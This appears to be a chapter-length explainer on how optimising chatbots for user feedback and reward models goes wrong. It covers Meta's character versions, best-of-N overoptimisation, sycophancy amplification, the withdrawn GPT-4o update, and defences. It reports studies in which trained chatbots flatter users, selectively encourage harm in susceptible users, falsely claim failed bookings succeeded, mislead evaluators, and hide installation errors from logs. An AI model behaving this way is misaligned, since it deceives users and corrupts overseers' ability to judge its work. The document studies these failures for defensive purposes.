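Meta's loop was much slower than Cursor's, with a new version every three to six weeks after the public launch in July 2024. Engagement is measured across many people over a week, so it can't be used directly to teach a model how to improve a particular reply. Nie and colleagues therefore trained reward models to approximate it. The main one learned from annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. Others learned from users' behaviour. One predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and another whether the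 user would give it a thumbs-up. Meta also tried predicting thumbs-down, "love" reactions and written feedback, but found only continuation and thumbs-up consistent enough to use.

In a small study, these two classifiers' scores correlated highly with those of the main reward model. But Nie and colleagues judged the classifiers unfit to serve as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four distortions.

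Feedback often comes late. Users tend to give their thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the earlier clarifying question. The classifier therefore favours long answers over questions, even when the question made the good answer possible. Composer's reward instead made questions too attractive.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the classifier learns to associate approval with flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

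The share of positive reactions differs between kinds of conversation. Suppose 90% of reactions in romantic role-play are positive, but only 60% of reactions to generated images are. A classifier can predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. If training used the classifier's predictions as a reward, the model might score higher by making any conversation sound more romantic.

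Finally, the classifiers relied too heavily on earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed the last ten replies will probably like the next one too, so the mood of the conversation predicts a thumbs-up better than the latest reply does. Predictions based on that mood are accurate, but they give the model little information about which of two replies to write.

All four are systematic errors, so data from more users would not remove them. A classifier can be very good at predicting what people will do and still be a poor reward, because it learned which replies came before a thumbs-up in past conversations, while training the model requires predicting which replies would cause one.

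Meta kept the two classifiers for a more limited use, in rejection sampling. Existing models write several replies to the same message, a reward model picks the best, and the new model is trained to imitate that reply. The classifiers' scores help to rank the replies. This limits the damage from a distorted score, which can only affect the choice among replies that the models already produce. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the model towards whatever scores highest, including replies unlike any that users have seen.

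### Version 12

The main reward model also had problems, which became clear with version 12 in November 2024. Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Version 12's win rate on conversations from ordinary users was 70.7%, the highest of any version. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, and breadth hardly changed.

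| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Engagement depth | Engagement breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% | +2.1% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% | +4.5% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% | +0.05% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% | +2.1% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% | +8.8% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% | +0.4% |

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Training had pushed the model towards kinds of reply that the reward model had seen too rarely to judge reliably. On internal conversations, in which staff and contractors tested the characters, the same reward model preferred the previous version. The behavioural classifiers would not have revealed the problem either, since their scores had trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

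Meta concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, but versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user conversations and still increased engagement substantially. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 or less for every other version released after the launch. However, neither rule has been tested much, because only version 12 clearly failed.

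Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. Retraining with the October data raised its accuracy on that month's comparisons to 72.1%. Newer conversations also helped the chat model. Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer conversations achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

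Training on a model's own recent conversations can reinforce its habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model may also have given higher scores to an excited tone, which tends to come with emojis. Meta now cleans up the conversations it trains on as well as checking the reward.

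### What the engagement figures measure

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement, but not all of the increase came from learning preferences. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, and Meta credits much of version 10's gain to characters that offered images without being asked.

The results are good evidence that Meta could make people use its characters more. Engagement was the goal and the only thing the A/B tests measured, so the results don't show whether people were better off. Someone who sends twice as many messages to an AI character may have found good company, or may be finding it hard to stop, as with the moreish videos Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Meta did track other qualities before release. As measured by a language-model judge, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions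 fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But a character can follow its instructions and still keep someone up too late. Meta asked Reels viewers whether the videos matched their interests, but Nie and colleagues report no comparable survey of people who chat with the characters.

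## When the system learns to win good feedback

Version 12 of Meta's AI characters scored highest on the company's reward model, yet engagement fell. Even random, unbiased errors in feedback can cause this kind of failure, because optimisation selects for high scores and some answers score highly only by mistake.

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 equally good answers, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error. The errors roughly cancel across all 100 answers, but the top score is likely to be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, because the top answer is the one with the largest positive error. Keeping only the top scorer is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. It does no harm here because the answers are equally good, but the inflated score makes the system look much better than it is.

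If the answers differ in quality, the winner is partly better and partly lucky. The second column below shows the inflation in the winner's score when all the answers are equally good. The third shows the winner's real advantage over an average answer when quality varies as much as the errors do. In that case, luck adds an equal amount to the winner's score.

| Number of answers | Inflation, equal answers | Real advantage, varied answers |
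|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

Choosing from more answers still helps in this case, although the scores exaggerate the benefit.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in best-of-N sampling, the frequency of very large errors determines whether selection eventually does harm. Suppose an answer scores 6. If errors are normally distributed, a quality of 3 and an error of 3 is about 8,000 times likelier than an average quality of 0 and an error of 6, so a very high score is good evidence of quality. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, the second combination is about 24 times likelier than the first. The winner's quality then rises at first as N grows, but eventually falls back to the average.

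Picking the highest-scoring answer can even do worse than picking at random if the reward model's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose 50 good answers are worth 1 each and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while 50 bad answers are worth 0 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The best-scoring good answer will score about 3.3 and the best-scoring bad one about 6.7. The winner will usually be bad, although the reward model ranks a good answer above a bad one 62% of the time. In one simulation that failed this way, Gui and colleagues found that the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

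Rare flaws in the reward model are also easy to miss because they barely change its average accuracy on a test. If the model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000, a system choosing from 10 answers will have an overrated one among its options about 1% of the time, and a system choosing from 1,000 will have at least one about 63% of the time.

Gui and colleagues found few failures on real data. In public sets of answers to maths, science, coding and other questions with checkable solutions, the only failures were in code generation. These sets had 32 answers per question, so the results don't show what happens when the system chooses from more. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem, one reward model failed when it received the answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked with 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. With the questions included, none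 of the reward models showed a clear decline.

Training against a reward model can go wrong in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, so that the true reward was known. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell, while the score it was trained on kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods:

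true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model or the data. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the true reward peaks when d is 2.7 and returns to its starting level when d is 7.4.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

Optimisation also magnifies systematic errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives how much from the exact solution for the ideal RLHF model. Suppose all answers that agree with a user's false claim have one reward and all answers that correct it have another. Then

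odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(optimisation strength × reward gap)

If the model agreed with the claim 20% of the time before training, and agreeing earns 1 more than correcting it, the model will agree 40% of the time at a strength of 1, 65% at 2 and 93% at 4. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time before training changes much less, and will agree just 0.7% of the time at a strength of 2.

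The paper measured the reward gap on many questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each question, public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model has, towards agreement or correction.

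### Exploiting errors and causing them

In all these examples, the system exploits errors that the scoring would have contained anyway. A system can also change the feedback itself by affecting what people know, believe or want when they give it. Composer did something similar when its broken tool calls kept its failures out of the training data. A chatbot that tells a user their flight is booked when it isn't changes the user's own judgment.

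If the winner among 100 equally good answers was just lucky, a fresh score from an independent judge will on average remove its whole lead of 2.5 standard deviations. But asking the deceived traveller again, or asking a thousand other people who have read only the chatbot's message, won't reveal the deception, because someone has to look at the booking to find it.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

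The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

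OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its reward signals, but invented ones show how an extra signal could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.4. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

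The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because thumbs-up ratings were both one of its measures and part of the reward. If people rate flattery too highly, the test and the reward will both be biased towards it.

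The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the episode is weak evidence about ratings alone. It also concerns one version of a model from 2025, so it can't show how sycophantic current models are.

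### Learning which users to manipulate

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, the new version talked to more users and learned from their ratings. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

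- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. The chatbot learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

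At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom disliked harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to it, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave it only to them.

A small minority of susceptible users is enough because the chatbot can treat people differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would earn an average of −0.96, and training would remove it. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can encourage only the susceptible users, so the ratings from the other 98% don't protect them.

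Two remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety data to the training did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but some of the chatbots learned to be harmful from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to spot.

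Williams and colleagues also asked a therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A model's stated reasons may therefore not reveal what it learned from the ratings.

The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. Language models played the users, and the researchers described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the chatbot didn't receive that description. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B, but harmful behavior also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Today's models are much more capable, which could make them better at resisting bad incentives or at exploiting them. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation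 more effective, but they couldn't test this because training on longer conversations was too unstable.

They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it. The model can still learn tactics that work on annotators in general.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked evaluators whether the results were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The models barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved their work more often. The last two columns count only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after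 training:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators were also more often completely confident in wrong answers to the story questions. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests evaluators wrote.

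In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the interpretation of the story results. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. Under those conditions, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, and the obvious way to raise its reward is to make its arguments more persuasive.

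Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain the lack of learning, but the change of model or another adjustment must explain part of the difference between the two studies.

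They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect. In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said truncation is common among developers with limited computing power. They also said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, since people with little time can't check long texts either.

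The original study is still good evidence that a model trained on a poorly informed reward can become better at fooling people. It is much weaker evidence that standard RLHF does this when the model and the reward model have the information they need. Current models can easily read a whole story, so the story results may not carry over to them. The more lasting concern is work that evaluators can't check properly in the time they have.

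### Seeing only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a system learns from RLHF when evaluators see only part of its work. They assume that an evaluator judges by the expected reward across everything that could have produced what the evaluator saw. Under this assumption, the system learns to do what looks best to the evaluator.

Their main example is an assistant installing software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with error messages hidden, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation. Suppose success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. The table compares the true average value of each option with how it looks to a trusting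 evaluator, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and to a suspicious one, who puts the chance at 90%:

| What the assistant does | True value | Looks to the trusting evaluator | Looks to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

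The trusting evaluator teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though nobody in this example judges carelessly. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

A suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. If only 10% of attempts would succeed, the assistant should skip the installation, because an honest attempt is worth −3.9 on average. But the suspicious evaluator rates a silent log at −5.4, so the assistant learns to make the attempt anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means doing worse work in order to look better. In another of their examples, an assistant fills the log with unwanted detail to show that it did the job. They prove that if standard RLHF settles on a policy that isn't the best, at least one of these problems must be present, provided that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on chance.

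A learner that knows what the evaluator saw and believed can correct for some of this. In four small simulations where standard RLHF failed, such a learner found the best policy in three, though one of those successes was luck. It can't always succeed, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Comparisons of logs therefore don't reveal how much the person minds the hiding. It's also hard to know what a real evaluator believes. The argument applies to models of any size or age, and especially to current agents that do much of their work out of the user's sight.

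### Deliberately false feedback

Some people deliberately give wrong feedback to change what the system tells others. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users, who could only rate answers, was enough to make a model spread false information. It also suggests that larger models and datasets don't necessarily make such an attack harder.

The usual corrections for noise offer little protection against coordinated false ratings, because they assume that errors are spread across the data or follow features such as length. Coordinated ratings can be a tiny share of all feedback and still outnumber the honest ratings on an obscure subject. A low overall flip rate therefore doesn't rule them out, and a developer has to check the facts in the responses users approved before training on them.

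### Limits on optimisation

The simplest defence against over-optimisation is to stop early. The drift penalty in RLHF seems to work mainly as a form of early stopping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, at any given amount of drift, a model trained with the penalty had no measurably higher true reward than one trained without it.

How soon to stop depends on how much the developer knows about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

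√(the smaller of the drift and the logarithm of the number of comparisons)

Beyond that point, further drift has no reliable target. Because of the logarithm, larger gains require far more comparisons. To double the gain, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 10¹⁶, along with four times as much drift. In the theory, random errors in the comparisons change the size of the gain but not this pattern. The formula also fitted experiments in which a large reward model stood in for people and smaller ones learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons.

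For best-of-N sampling, Gui and colleagues propose a cap on the number of candidates. They use answers whose correctness is known to check whether the highest-scoring ones are worse than average. If they are, they set a cap and test it on different data. The cap reliably helped where the check predicted it would, but the check requires such answers. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that well-tuned best-of-N sampling is close to the best possible way to achieve a high win rate, though it remains open to reward hacking. They also offer a variant that provably removes this weakness. Their guarantees require a reasonably good reward model.

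Limiting optimisation works well against random errors, since a little selection captures much of the benefit, but it works less well against a shared bias. In the sycophancy example, lowering the optimisation strength from 4 to 2 reduces the rate of agreement from 93% to 65%, still more than three times the original 20%. Correcting for one known bias doesn't necessarily help either. In the work on DPO, a correction for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

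### Penalties for uncertainty

Another defence is to trust high scores less when they are uncertain. A simple version trains five reward models and subtracts the spread of their scores from the average. Suppose all five models give one answer a 3, and they give another answer 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 4.2, but subtracting its spread of 4.4 leaves -0.2, so the first answer ranks higher.

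*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement between models with disagreement between annotators. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% and still prevented nearly all safety violations when the annotations were noisy. But the tests used simple grid worlds and simulated robots, with three artificial annotators, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work for chatbots.

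The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the models or annotators disagree most. This is reasonable for unfamiliar answers and random mistakes. But if all five reward models learned from people who like flattery, they may all give a flattering answer a 5, making the penalty zero. The method could also penalise a good answer that people disagree about because they want different things.

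### Judging after the outcome

People may judge advice better once they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on two kinds of judgement, one made straight after the conversation and the other made after a simulation had shown the shopper whether the product met their needs. An assistant can raise an immediate rating by promising too much, but the promise doesn't change what the simulation shows about the product.

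Language models gave the judgements used in training, and 200 people then tried the finished assistants. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met an assigned requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution:

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on later judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
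| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the second assistant. This is the strongest result for any of the defences here, because it compares people's later judgements with an objective measure of benefit. However, the assistants were based on Llama-3-8B, and the shop had clear requirements and outcomes that were easier to simulate reliably than those of a decision such as whether to leave a job.

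Real long-term feedback would avoid the simulation, but it arrives slowly and depends on many things besides the system's behavior. Waiting for it also gives the system more time to change what the person wants, and so how they will judge the system.

### Separate tests for sycophancy and manipulation

A developer can also test for a particular problem without relying on user approval. The reward-gap measurements in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* predicted whether optimisation would make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, so they can serve as an early warning. The paper also derives the smallest penalty that would stop agreement with false claims from increasing. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the paper did not test the penalty in training.

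Standard tests can miss behaviour that appears only with certain people. Williams and colleagues ran existing sycophancy and toxicity tests on their manipulative chatbots, and the scores were often barely different from the original model's. When only 2% of users had been susceptible during training, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores but didn't make that chatbot much less harmful.

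More realistic tests measure effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change, since the tactics may fail.

To catch targeted behaviour, testers also need conversations like those the system learned from. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with them. Even if the chatbot misled all of those users, the problem rate across the sample would be just 2%. Developers would have to examine conversations with vulnerable users separately, which means deciding in advance what might make someone vulnerable.
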